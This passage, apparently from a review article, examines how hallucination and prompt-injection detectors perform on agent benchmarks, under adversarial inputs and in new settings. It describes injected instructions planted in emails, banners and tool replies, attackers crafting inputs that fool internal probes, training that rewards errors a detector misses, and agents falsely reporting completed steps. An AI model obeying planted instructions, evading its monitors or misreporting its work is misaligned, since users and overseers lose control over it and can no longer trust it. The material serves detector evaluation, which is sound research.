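Bouchard and Chauhan scored each gpt-4o-mini run by the confidence of its least confident turn. On the shop tasks, this score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.72 (±0.09). On the phone company's tasks, its AUROC was 0.24 (±0.09). An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that the score ranked runs backward, as the probes did with negated statements. A random failed run had a higher confidence score than a random successful one 76% of the time.

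Such reversals are real but less common than the point estimates suggest. Of 240 results for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5, but only 21 had a 95% interval entirely below it. If the scores were unrelated to success, about 6 intervals would fall entirely below 0.5 by chance, although results from the same runs are not independent. Fifteen of the 21 results came from the phone company's tasks.

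One possible cause is the text of tool calls. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the model gave low probabilities to the tokens of correct tool calls in an airline run, probably because they are rarer than ordinary sentences. An agent that makes all the necessary calls could then look less confident than one that only chats with the customer. Repetition could have a similar effect. Ma and colleagues found that the riskiest steps in failed runs tended to repeat earlier ones, and a model usually gives repeated text high probability. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both would make the direction of the error depend on the task and the model, as it does in these results.

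Agreement between runs can mislead for a different reason. An agent can fail the same way repeatedly, just as a language model can repeat a misconception. Bouchard and Chauhan used a language model to classify whether pairs of runs reached the same outcome. On τ²-bench, it classified the outcomes as the same for 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded and 40% of pairs in which both failed. Repeated identical failures might explain why tool agreement scored only 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B on the airline tasks, since that model failed 31 of the 50 tasks in all four runs.

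Repeat runs are also impractical for many real tasks. An agent can't book a real flight four times to compare the results, so the method needs a copy of the environment where actions have no real consequences. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a safer version with gpt-4o-mini. They kept the record of the run fixed and sampled only the next action, without carrying it out. This version's AUROC on the airline tasks was at most 0.588, compared with 0.647 when the judge compared complete runs. The intervals are wide, so the difference could be due to chance.

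### Methods designed for agents

If tool calls look risky because they are rare, one remedy is to subtract how unusual the text is in general. Oh and colleagues do this by comparing an agent's model with an earlier version of it, from before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior. Each token's score, called progress advantage, is

log p_after − log p_before

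where p_after and p_before are the probabilities that the two versions give the token. For example, a token in a tool call might have a probability of 0.20 after training and 0.05 before, which gives log 4, or 1.39. A word in a polite sentence with a probability of 0.9 in both versions gets 0. Raw probability would treat the tool call as the riskier of the two, while progress advantage treats it as something that training encouraged. Under idealized assumptions, including that training reached the best possible policy, the score is proportional to how much better an action is than the average action at that point.

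On τ²-bench, progress advantage had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87 across four models on the airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on the shop tasks. A confidence score computed from the trained model alone had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.37 to 0.61 on the shop tasks. The researchers chose how to combine scores across tokens and steps separately for each application, which can inflate results when there are so few tasks, but they report that a single fixed rule also beat the other methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, beat progress advantage in one of the four comparisons on the airline tasks and three of the four on the shop tasks.

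Progress advantage requires access to two versions of a model, and companies rarely release both. A developer can instead score the runs with a different model. With Gemma4-4B and its earlier version as the scorers, the method had AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.727 on airline runs by two Qwen models.

Another approach, RUPA by Ma and colleagues, tries to account for early errors that affect later steps. It links each step to the earlier steps that it follows, repeats or responds to. A step's risk is its own uncertainty plus a weighted average of the risk of the steps linked to it, with older steps counting less. In the flight example, an error message after the July search would also raise the risk of the booking. But if every tool reply looked normal and the model was confident, RUPA would have little risk to pass on to later steps.

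The table shows AUROCs on τ²-bench for the probability of the text, the best of three earlier methods designed for agents, and RUPA.

| Model | Text probability | Best earlier agent method | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
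| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

RUPA beat text probability on all six models, by 0.07 on average, but scores varied more between models than between methods. Text probability scored 0.83 for Gemma4-31B, higher than RUPA scored for any of the other five models. An earlier method beat RUPA on two models on this benchmark, but RUPA had the best average for every model across this and two other benchmarks. The links between steps seem to help, since replacing them with random links lowered RUPA's average AUROC for MiniMax-M2.7 across the three benchmarks from 0.718 to 0.681.

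RUPA's scores can also guide an agent while it works. When Qwen3.5-27B generated several possible actions at each step and took the one with the lowest RUPA risk score, it solved 21.3% of tasks on a command-line benchmark, compared with 10.5% when it chose at random and 14.1% using entropy. So a modest improvement in detection can be useful if the agent has alternative actions to choose from.

### Finding the step that went wrong

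When a detector flags a whole run, a reviewer still has to find the error. *AgentHallu* tests whether language models can find it. It contains 693 runs, averaging 7.6 steps each, and 443 of the runs ended in a wrong answer. People labelled the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right. A run that recovers from an error therefore counts as free of hallucination.

When given the complete run, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the responsible step in 41.1% of the bad runs, the highest rate among 13 models. Random guessing found it in 8.7%. GPT-5 found it in 32.7% with the complete run, and in 42.7% when it read the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error, which used more than three times as many tokens.

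Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. Five commercial models located 11.6% of them on average, which the abstract of *AgentHallu* mistakenly gives as the best model's accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 located the most, 19.4%. The percentages imply that Claude located 20 of 103 cases. Some of these errors are failures to call a necessary tool, so there is no sentence containing the error for a judge to point to.

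Models were better at detecting that a run had gone wrong than at finding the step where it did. GPT-5's results imply a sensitivity of about 64% and a specificity of about 83%. If the bad runs it missed also count as failures to find the step, GPT-5 found the right step in about half of the bad runs it flagged.

The way the benchmark's cases were selected probably makes these models look worse than they would on ordinary runs. Its designers had four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge every run, and removed the runs on which all four agreed. They also removed runs that stopped without giving an answer. Both rules leave out easy cases, so spectrum bias lowers measured accuracy here, whereas it raised measured accuracy in most of the earlier examples. Scores are lower than on HaluEval and RAGTruth, which the designers attribute to longer runs and a wider range of errors, but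 this filtering could explain much of the difference.

Longer runs seem to make the task harder. Averaged over three models, accuracy in locating the step fell from 29.9% in runs of up to five steps to 11.4% in runs of eleven or more. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a longer run has more steps to choose from. People found the task difficult too. Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators chose the same step 78% of the time, even though they knew the correct answer and had suggestions from language models. Those suggestions could have biased the labels toward the models that made them.

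### Judges and checklists in industrial tasks

*Beyond Final Answers* comes closer than τ²-bench to measuring hallucination itself. Its dataset, Trajel, contains 225 runs by agents that answer questions about industrial equipment. Reviewers labelled each run without seeing a judge model's verdict, and found hallucinations in 153 of the 224 runs with a complete label.

| | Reviewer found a hallucination | Reviewer found none | Total |
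|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model flagged the run | 141 | 36 | 177 |
| Judge model did not flag it | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| Total | 153 | 71 | 224 |

The judge's F1 was 0.855, but hallucinations are so common in this dataset that flagging every run would give 0.812. The judge flagged 92% of the runs with hallucinations and 51% of the runs without them. If only 10% of runs had hallucinations, those rates would give a PPV of 17%, compared with 80% here.

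The judge and the reviewers agreed on 78.6% of runs, but given how often each found hallucinations, they would have agreed on 60.6% by chance. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is therefore (0.786 − 0.606)/(1 − 0.606), or about 0.456, which people usually call moderate. This κ compares the judge with people, so it doesn't measure how well people agree with one another. The judge identified 82% of the cases in which an agent skipped a step or falsely claimed to have completed one, but only 18% of references to earlier results that didn't exist.

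The researchers trained three classifiers on the runs, and the best had an AUROC of 0.689. They report no AUROC for the judge, but its yes-or-no verdicts correspond to an AUROC of (1 + 0.922 − 0.507)/2, or about 0.71. The best classifier therefore ranked runs about as well as the judge, which is a fair result given how little training data it had.

A single flag, which records whether a run's reasoning was clear and justified, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.908. Of the 158 runs without the flag, 149 contained hallucinations, compared with 5 of the 55 runs that had it. (These counts are calculated from the published rates.) *Beyond Final Answers* recommends such flags as a practical way to monitor agents in real time. But the benchmark's software sets the flag when a run ends, so it can't currently be used to stop an agent partway through.

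The flag is also probably not an independent predictor. An agent that invents a finding has not justified it, so judging whether the reasoning is justified already involves much of the checking needed to find hallucinations. A match between the flag and a hallucination is therefore more like agreement between two overlapping assessments than a forecast of one from the other. A measurement that software could take without judging the answer, such as whether a tool returned an empty reply, would be a more convincing early warning.

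### The missing transfer test

None of these agent studies took a probe trained on question answering and applied it unchanged to an agent, so they don't measure how much worse such a probe would perform. Healy and colleagues and the workshop paper trained their probes on tool calls, and the Trajel classifiers learned from agent runs. The τ²-bench studies mostly tested scores that need no labelled examples. Bouchard and Chauhan came closest to a direct transfer when they used a method from question answering to check whether the final messages of repeated runs contradict one another. It reached 0.832 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks but was at or below chance for several models on the phone company's tasks.

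SAPLMA and similar probes would probably lose a lot of accuracy when transferred to agents, because they learn to separate true from false statements about the world, while an agent's last message is often about what it has just done. Whether "I have emailed your colleague" is true depends on the record of tool calls, which a probe doesn't learn to check from a trivia dataset. But transfer would not explain the whole drop in accuracy, since average token probability, which needs no training, also did badly on the airline tasks.

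The models in these studies are also older or smaller than the strongest ones in use in late 2026. The five models Bouchard and Chauhan tested include gpt-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, the probes for tool calls cover models of up to 20 billion parameters, and AgentHallu's judges are from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer judges may well find more errors. But companies don't consistently provide token probabilities for their best models, as Oh, Park and colleagues point out, and outsiders can't read the activations of closed models. For those models, outsiders mostly have to choose among judges, stated confidence and repeat runs.

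A detector's warnings are also less likely to be correct when the agent fails less often. On the phone company's tasks, gpt-4o-mini failed 89% of the time and Kimi-K2.5 failed 3.5% of the time. A detector with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% would have a PPV of 97% on gpt-4o-mini and 11% on Kimi-K2.5. The better agent's few failures may also be harder to detect, which would make its PPV lower than 11%.

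## What changes when inputs are chosen to mislead?

When the mix of cases in ordinary use differs from a benchmark's, a developer can sample real outputs and reweight the results to estimate how well the detector works in practice. That estimate can quickly become useless if someone who benefits from an undetected error can choose the questions, documents or web pages that the model reads.

A detector's overall sensitivity is lowest when every error is of the kind it misses most. For example, the hypothetical detector that catches 77% of errors when most are blatant catches only 32% when all of them are subtle. The relevant figure is therefore the detector's sensitivity to the hardest kind of error that someone could realistically cause. The same applies to specificity if someone wants to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

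Worst-subgroup accuracy is harder to measure than average accuracy. Suppose a test set has ten kinds of error with 20 examples each, and the detector's true sensitivity is 77% for every kind. The lowest of the ten measured sensitivities will be about 62% on average, purely by chance. A developer who finds a weak subgroup therefore needs new examples of it to estimate the detector's true sensitivity there.

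Studies that separate errors by type suggest that detectors may do worst on confident errors about well-known subjects. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that every measure it tested was better at detecting severe factual errors than mild ones. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), seven uncertainty-based detectors gave an average score of 0.61 to responses that expressed uncertainty, but only 0.54 and 0.43 to two kinds of hallucination. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that detectors do poorly when an error comes from the same recall process as a correct answer, which happens more often on popular topics.

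### Misleading the model or the detector

Some inputs mislead the language model into errors it would otherwise have avoided. For example, a user might ask why a drug cures a disease that it doesn't cure, or a web page might contain a false figure. If the detector scores these errors as it did in testing, its measured accuracy on them still applies.

Other inputs change the detector's score without making the output more accurate. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) warn that an attacker who knows about a probe can look for inputs that make the hidden states seem harmless. The detector's accuracy could then fall below its accuracy on the worst subgroup in the original test, because the scores within each subgroup have changed.

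A developer can also create the problem by rewarding a model for low risk scores during training. The model can earn the reward by making fewer errors or by making errors that the detector misses, and the developer can't tell which from the scores alone. Finding out requires labels from a check that wasn't used in training.

### A probe that detected a banner

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's request. Kale and Vishwanath mention a single email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker. Injections are a different target condition from hallucination, but researchers look for them with the same kind of probe.

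*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a 2026 ICML paper, examines a probe with an AUROC of 0.998. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, appear to describe the same experiment in more detail. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots as well as text. They added a malicious instruction at one step of each task, as a banner on the screenshot, in the page's underlying text or in a tool's reply. They trained a separate logistic regression probe for each location.

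The probe for banners scored 0.998 on 20 tasks it had not seen. Its labels recorded only whether the researchers had inserted something at that step. They didn't distinguish malicious text from harmless text or record whether the agent would have obeyed, so the score doesn't establish that the model recognizes malicious instructions internally.

Li, Fan and Zhuang also tested a detector that used four numbers and nothing from inside the model: the step's position, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. For instructions in page text and tool replies, its AUROC was 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probes. The score had to be perfect, because the last number is zero for every clean step and positive for every altered one. A detector could therefore pass the test without reading the text, but this doesn't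 show that the probes relied on length. A second check, which compared the attacks with harmless text of roughly equal length, is more informative. The probes usually scored the harmless text higher than the attack, with AUROCs of about 0.36.

Length explained little of the score for banners, so the second check changed the banner's text but kept its position, size, font and color.

| Banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
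|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | n/a |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Colored rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe distinguished gibberish from clean pages as well as it distinguished real attacks from clean pages, but it couldn't tell gibberish from real attacks. It tended to score malicious instructions above harmless ones, so it may respond partly to meaning, but there were only five harmless instructions. The gibberish kept the attacks' punctuation and capitalization, so the probe could also be responding to style.

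An earlier check had been falsely reassuring. The probe barely separated clean pages from pages with a harmless banner (0.537), but that banner also differed from the attacks in color and length. Harmless cases test a probe fairly only if they share the features it might detect instead of the target.

In clinical terms, the labels were an accurate reference standard for the wrong target condition. More data with the same labels would have made the 0.998 more precise, but it still would not have been evidence about malicious instructions. The experiment covers one model and 20 test tasks, and the 95% interval for the comparison with gibberish runs from 0.33 to 0.65, so the probe might still have a modest ability to tell malicious instructions from gibberish.

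Kale and Vishwanath found a similar problem in six text models working on simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. Seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts gave AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98. They then added to the training data harmless cases that matched the attacks in position or formatting. The table shows the median share of cases that the same type of classifier flagged when trained with and without these additions.

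| Case | Familiar applications, usual training | Familiar applications, matched cases added | New applications, usual training | New applications, matched cases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment without the injection | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless text in the attack's format | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

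The training data contained no harmless instructions to people, so the drop in that row shows that the benefit extends beyond the kinds of cases added. But in new applications, the improved probe missed 42% of plain-text attacks at its default threshold.

A probe that correctly detects injections may not show whether the agent obeyed them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports separate AUROCs for attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. For the model Gemma, the J-Lens detector scored 0.788 on failed attacks but 0.519, close to chance, on successful ones. An average over both would hide its weakness on the attacks that do harm.

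### Negated and reworded statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether simple negation could mislead truth probes. They rebuilt SAPLMA for a larger model, LLaMA-30B. A probe trained on other topics correctly classified 83% of statements about scientific facts, but only 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Guessing would give about 50%. For statements about companies, negation lowered accuracy from 72% to 56%. Adding the original facts and some negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that was only correlated with truth in the training data.

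Later results suggest that this failure is not inevitable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although success meant only an AUROC above 0.5. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes directly on negated statements and found no loss of accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B. A model can therefore separate true from false statements in both forms even if a probe trained on one form fails on the other.

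Haller and colleagues found that other changes lowered AUROC even when they trained and tested each probe on statements altered in the same way, so collecting new labels would not fully restore accuracy. They added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences in an unusual word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. One of the steepest declines was in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B.

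Tests of rewording give different results, probably because they change the text by different amounts. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), AUROC fell from nearly 1.0 to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the researchers reworded the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.926 for reworded answers to unseen questions. But its rewordings only add a phrase such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put" before the original answer, which is a much easier test.

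### False premises and misleading conversations

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a study of health questions in which models agreed with a false claim more often when the user's question presupposed it more strongly. That result is about models, not detectors, but it means that users can increase the share of this kind of error through their wording.

A long conversation can also change how a probe scores a statement. Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B for *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). To make the probe more robust, they included training examples in which the user had told the model to give the opposite of the true answer. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe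 still ranked answers to basic science questions correctly, but it began ranking false answers above true ones on the conversation's topic. A developer who tested the probe during such a conversation with only general knowledge questions would miss this failure.

Even an uninformative follow-up can affect a probe. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a correctness probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then had the user ask each question again. On 79 of the 80 questions that the model still got wrong, the probe became more confident in the answer. This pattern did not hold up on new questions for four other models, so it may be specific to a few models. By contrast, the model's own estimate that its answer was true barely changed when the user asked again, but dropped by 0.85 on average when the user talked the model out of a correct answer.

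von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Many failed, particularly when true and false answers followed the same character description. To find out why, the researchers built three tests that set truth against something that usually accompanies it: a likely answer, agreement with the character's beliefs, or obedience to instructions. In the last of these, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to prefer "(13)" to "[11]". Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new probe with more varied training data passed all three.

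### The polygraph as a precedent

The polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, has a similar problem. Dubanowska and colleagues also draw this comparison, and recommend detecting specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination instead of using a general detector.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies of accuracy. All of them covered specific incidents, typically mock crimes, whereas the government wanted to screen employees for any past breach of security. The Council concluded that the polygraph did much better than chance on specific incidents when examinees weren't trained to beat it, but that this didn't justify using it for screening. It illustrated the difficulty with 10,000 imaginary employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index (equivalent to an AUROC) of 0.90.

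| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

These numbers apply only if the spies don't try to beat the test. The Council found that some countermeasures apparently work in the laboratory, and warned that people who pose major security threats have the strongest reasons to learn them. Suppose eight of the ten spies learn to fail only as often as loyal employees do, 16% of the time at the lower threshold. The test would then catch about three spies instead of eight. Its overall accuracy would stay at about 84%, because so few of the people tested are spies. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that the US department stopped using polygraphs for general screening in October 2006.

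Detecting hallucinations differs from screening for spies in several ways. A spy intends to deceive, but most hallucinations don't require intent. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a lie detector that gave low scores when researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with false ones, so a good lie detector can be a poor hallucination detector. Hallucinations are also far more common than spies. At a prevalence of 5%, the polygraph in the first row would have a PPV of 21%. Reviewers can often check a flagged claim against a source or a record of tool calls, whereas the Council noted that there is no more accurate test to follow a polygraph. Researchers can also run a model on thousands of matched inputs, which they can't do with a human examinee, but an attacker with a copy of the model can practice just as easily.

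### What robustness tests can establish

A robustness test can refute a broad claim with a few well-chosen cases, as the scrambled banners did, but passing one supports only a narrow claim. For example, the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues is robust to the three confusions they tested, but it could still be tracking some other feature that usually accompanies truth.

Testing a detector on a large random sample of errors doesn't show that it will stop an attacker. If it catches all 300 errors in the sample, its miss rate on errors drawn in the same way is probably below 1%. But an attacker can keep trying and use whatever works. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the detector, which is consistent with the test result, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

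Testers who know about the detector and try to get errors past it provide better evidence. Apart from sampling error, the lowest sensitivity they measure is an upper limit on the detector's worst-case sensitivity, since a more skilled or persistent attacker might push it lower. If they find no weakness, the result means little without a description of what they knew, what access they had and how long they tried.

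## When can accuracy measured in one setting be predicted in another?

A detector's accuracy on a random sample of trivia questions is a good predictor of its accuracy on the rest of the collection. It is a good predictor of accuracy on legal questions only if the two settings are alike in the ways that affect accuracy, or if a developer can adjust for the differences. Epidemiologists call a result transportable when either condition holds.

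Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) distinguish transportability from generalizability in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*. Suppose researchers build a model that predicts heart disease in patients at Manchester hospitals. Using it in hospitals across the UK is a question of generalizability, because the Manchester patients are a non-random sample of that wider population. Using it on people who visit a family doctor is a question of transportability, because they form a separate population. Moving a hallucination detector from one trivia dataset to trivia in general resembles the first case, while moving it from trivia to agents resembles the second.

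### If only the prevalence changes

If errors become rarer but wrong outputs and correct outputs each keep the same distribution of scores, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the developer can calculate the new PPV by updating only the prevalence. This works when a benchmark's designer has dropped correct answers at random so that half of the remaining answers are wrong, because putting them back changes only the prevalence. In other cases, whatever changes the prevalence can also change sensitivity and specificity.

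*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) illustrates this with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In its partly invented numbers, 10.9% of one population gets the disease, and 30% of people with the variant (carriers) do. In a second population, where the variant and the other causes are all more common, the disease affects 17.6% of people and 40% of carriers. If we assumed that PPV stayed the same, we would predict 30% for carriers in the second population. Assuming constant sensitivity and specificity gives 42.9%, which is closer to 40% but still wrong, because both measures depend on how common the other causes are.

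*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) suggests how to choose between the two assumptions. In diagnosis, the disease often causes the test result, so a change in prevalence need not affect how well the test separates sick people from healthy ones. In prognosis, the test often measures something that contributes to the disease. If that factor becomes more common, the predicted risks stay accurate, but the test becomes better or worse at separating people who will develop the disease from those who won't.

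Hallucination detectors can work in either way. A judge model that spots a false date responds to the error itself, while a probe that detects obscure questions responds to something that makes errors more likely. Suppose such a probe flags every obscure question. The language model gets 40% of obscure questions and 5% of familiar ones wrong. If a quarter of the questions are obscure, prevalence is about 14%, sensitivity is 73% and the false positive rate is 17%. If half are obscure, prevalence rises to 22.5%, and the formula gives a PPV of 55%. The true PPV is 40% in both cases, because the false positive rate has risen to 39%.

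### If the mix of known cases changes

Tests are often more accurate for some groups than for others. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease with a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people whose systolic blood pressure was 100 to 140, but only 3.8 in people with higher readings. If accuracy within each group stays the same, a researcher can predict overall accuracy in a new population by reweighting. For a detector,

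Se* = Σ Se_k × q_k*

where Se* is the overall sensitivity in the new setting, Se_k is the sensitivity for errors of kind k, and q_k* is the share of errors in the new setting that are of that kind. Specificity follows the same rule, using kinds of correct output.

The detector in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.77 on a benchmark where 80% of errors are blatant. If only 20% of errors are blatant in use, reweighting its benchmark results for blatant and subtle errors predicts a sensitivity of 0.43, without testing the detector again. This prediction depends mostly on the benchmark's few subtle errors, so it is less precise than the benchmark's size suggests. With 1,000 benchmark errors, 200 of them subtle, the 95% margin is about 5 percentage points. With 100 errors, 20 of them subtle, it is about 16 points.

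A developer rarely knows the mix of errors in a new setting, since finding it out takes labels. Biostatisticians have worked on methods that use features anyone can observe instead. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, showed how to estimate a model's average error in a population with no labels. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, extended the approach to sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUROC. One of their estimators gives each labelled case a weight w, which is larger if cases with the same features are more common in the new population:

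Se* = (sum of w over wrong outputs that the detector flagged) / (sum of w over all wrong outputs)

In an invented example, 80% of a benchmark's answers are short and 20% are long, and in use the proportions are reversed. Each short answer therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each long one gets 0.8/0.2, or 4.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
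| Wrong | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Wrong and flagged | 64 | 30 | 94 |
| Wrong, after weighting | 20 | 240 | 260 |
| Wrong and flagged, after weighting | 16 | 120 | 136 |

Sensitivity is 67% (94/140) on the benchmark and 52% (136/260) after weighting. The developer needed only the answer lengths from the new setting.

Another estimator uses each unlabelled output's features, including the detector's score, to predict the chance that the output is wrong. It then adds up these chances for the flagged outputs and for all outputs. A third estimator combines the two methods. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the weights or the predicted chances are right.

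All three estimators assume that outputs with the same features are equally likely to be wrong in both settings. The 2024 paper also shows how to relax this assumption by multiplying the odds of an error by the same factor for every combination of features. For example, a factor of 2 raises a 30% error rate for long answers to 46%. A developer can't determine the factor from unlabelled data alone, but can solve for it if they know the overall error rate in the new setting.

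### If the scores themselves change

Reweighting fails if the same kind of error gets a different score in the new setting, like the mistake that scored 2.5 in a trivia answer but 0.3 in a legal memo. If the average score of blatant errors fell that far and the threshold stayed at 1.28, the detector would catch 16% of them instead of 89%. The developer can't estimate this drop from trivia data, so they have to label some memos. Researchers have measured large losses in performance when moving probes between tasks, which suggests that such changes are common.

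### Drawing the assumptions

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a way to record which of these changes a researcher expects, called a selection diagram. It starts as a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The researcher then adds a square marked S pointing to each variable whose underlying process might differ between the two populations. A researcher who leaves out a square is claiming that the process behind that variable is the same in both. Pearl and Bareinboim mainly use these diagrams to transport the effects of treatments, but the reasoning also applies to statistical relationships such as a detector's accuracy.

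A simple diagram for a detector has four variables: the user's request, the output (correct, or wrong in a particular way), the detector's score and the reviewer's label. Arrows run from the request to the output and the score, and from the output to the score and the label. A square pointing to a variable means that the variable may be generated differently in the two settings, and the developer's task depends on which variables have squares.

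| S points to | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Users ask about different topics | Reweight by type of request, without new labels |
| Output | The model makes different errors on the same requests | Label a sample to find the new mix of errors, then reweight |
| Score | The same error now gets a different score | Measure accuracy again with new labels |
| Label | Reviewers adopt a stricter definition of hallucination | Relabel the old outputs under the new definition |

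The diagram matters because the same data can call for different adjustments. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, researchers can weight each age group's result by its share of New York's population. But suppose they recorded language skills instead of age, and those skills differ between the cities. The recorded skills alone can't show whether the difference reflects age, in which case researchers may need to reweight, or only that New Yorkers learn languages younger, in which case reweighting would introduce an error.

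Answer length can mislead a developer in the same way. In the example above, weighting by length lowered sensitivity from 67% to 52%. That adjustment makes sense if answers are longer because users ask harder questions. If they are longer only because the developer told the model to be more polite, and the detector ignores the padding, sensitivity is still 67%, even though the share of long answers is 80% in both cases.

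### Errors that the benchmark doesn't contain

Reweighting requires some labelled examples of every kind of case that occurs in the new setting, a condition statisticians call overlap, or positivity. A trivia benchmark can't meet this condition for an agent that falsely reports having sent an email, because no trivia answer contains that error.

Suppose 30% of errors in use are of a kind that the benchmark lacks, and the other 70% are the mix of blatant and subtle errors for which reweighting predicted 0.43. If s is the unknown sensitivity for the new kind,

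Se* = 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × s

The detector might catch none of the new errors or all of them, so overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60. At a prevalence of 20% and a false positive rate of 10%, PPV could be anywhere from 43% to 60%.

More benchmark data of the old kind would make the 0.43 more precise but would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of errors that the benchmark lacks, 0.30. A few labels for the new errors would help much more. If the developer finds 50 of these errors and the detector caught 20, s is probably between 0.28 and 0.54, which narrows the range for overall sensitivity to about 0.38 to 0.46.

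A nearly empty category causes a similar problem. If only two of the benchmark's 1,000 errors are of the new kind, each has to represent 15% of the errors in use, so catching or missing one changes the estimate by 15 percentage points. Combining benchmarks can help, since Steingrimsson and colleagues require only that each kind of case occur in at least one of the source studies.

If the developer's features don't distinguish the missing errors, nothing in the calculation will show it. For example, agents' messages and trivia answers may overlap in length and topic. Weighting by those features would produce a single figure, with no sign that it depends on the detector catching false reports of completed work as often as it catches wrong trivia answers.

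### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already learned that a model's published accuracy can be a very poor guide to its accuracy in a new setting. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a hospital software company, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

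In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A change in prevalence alone can't explain a difference in AUROC. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

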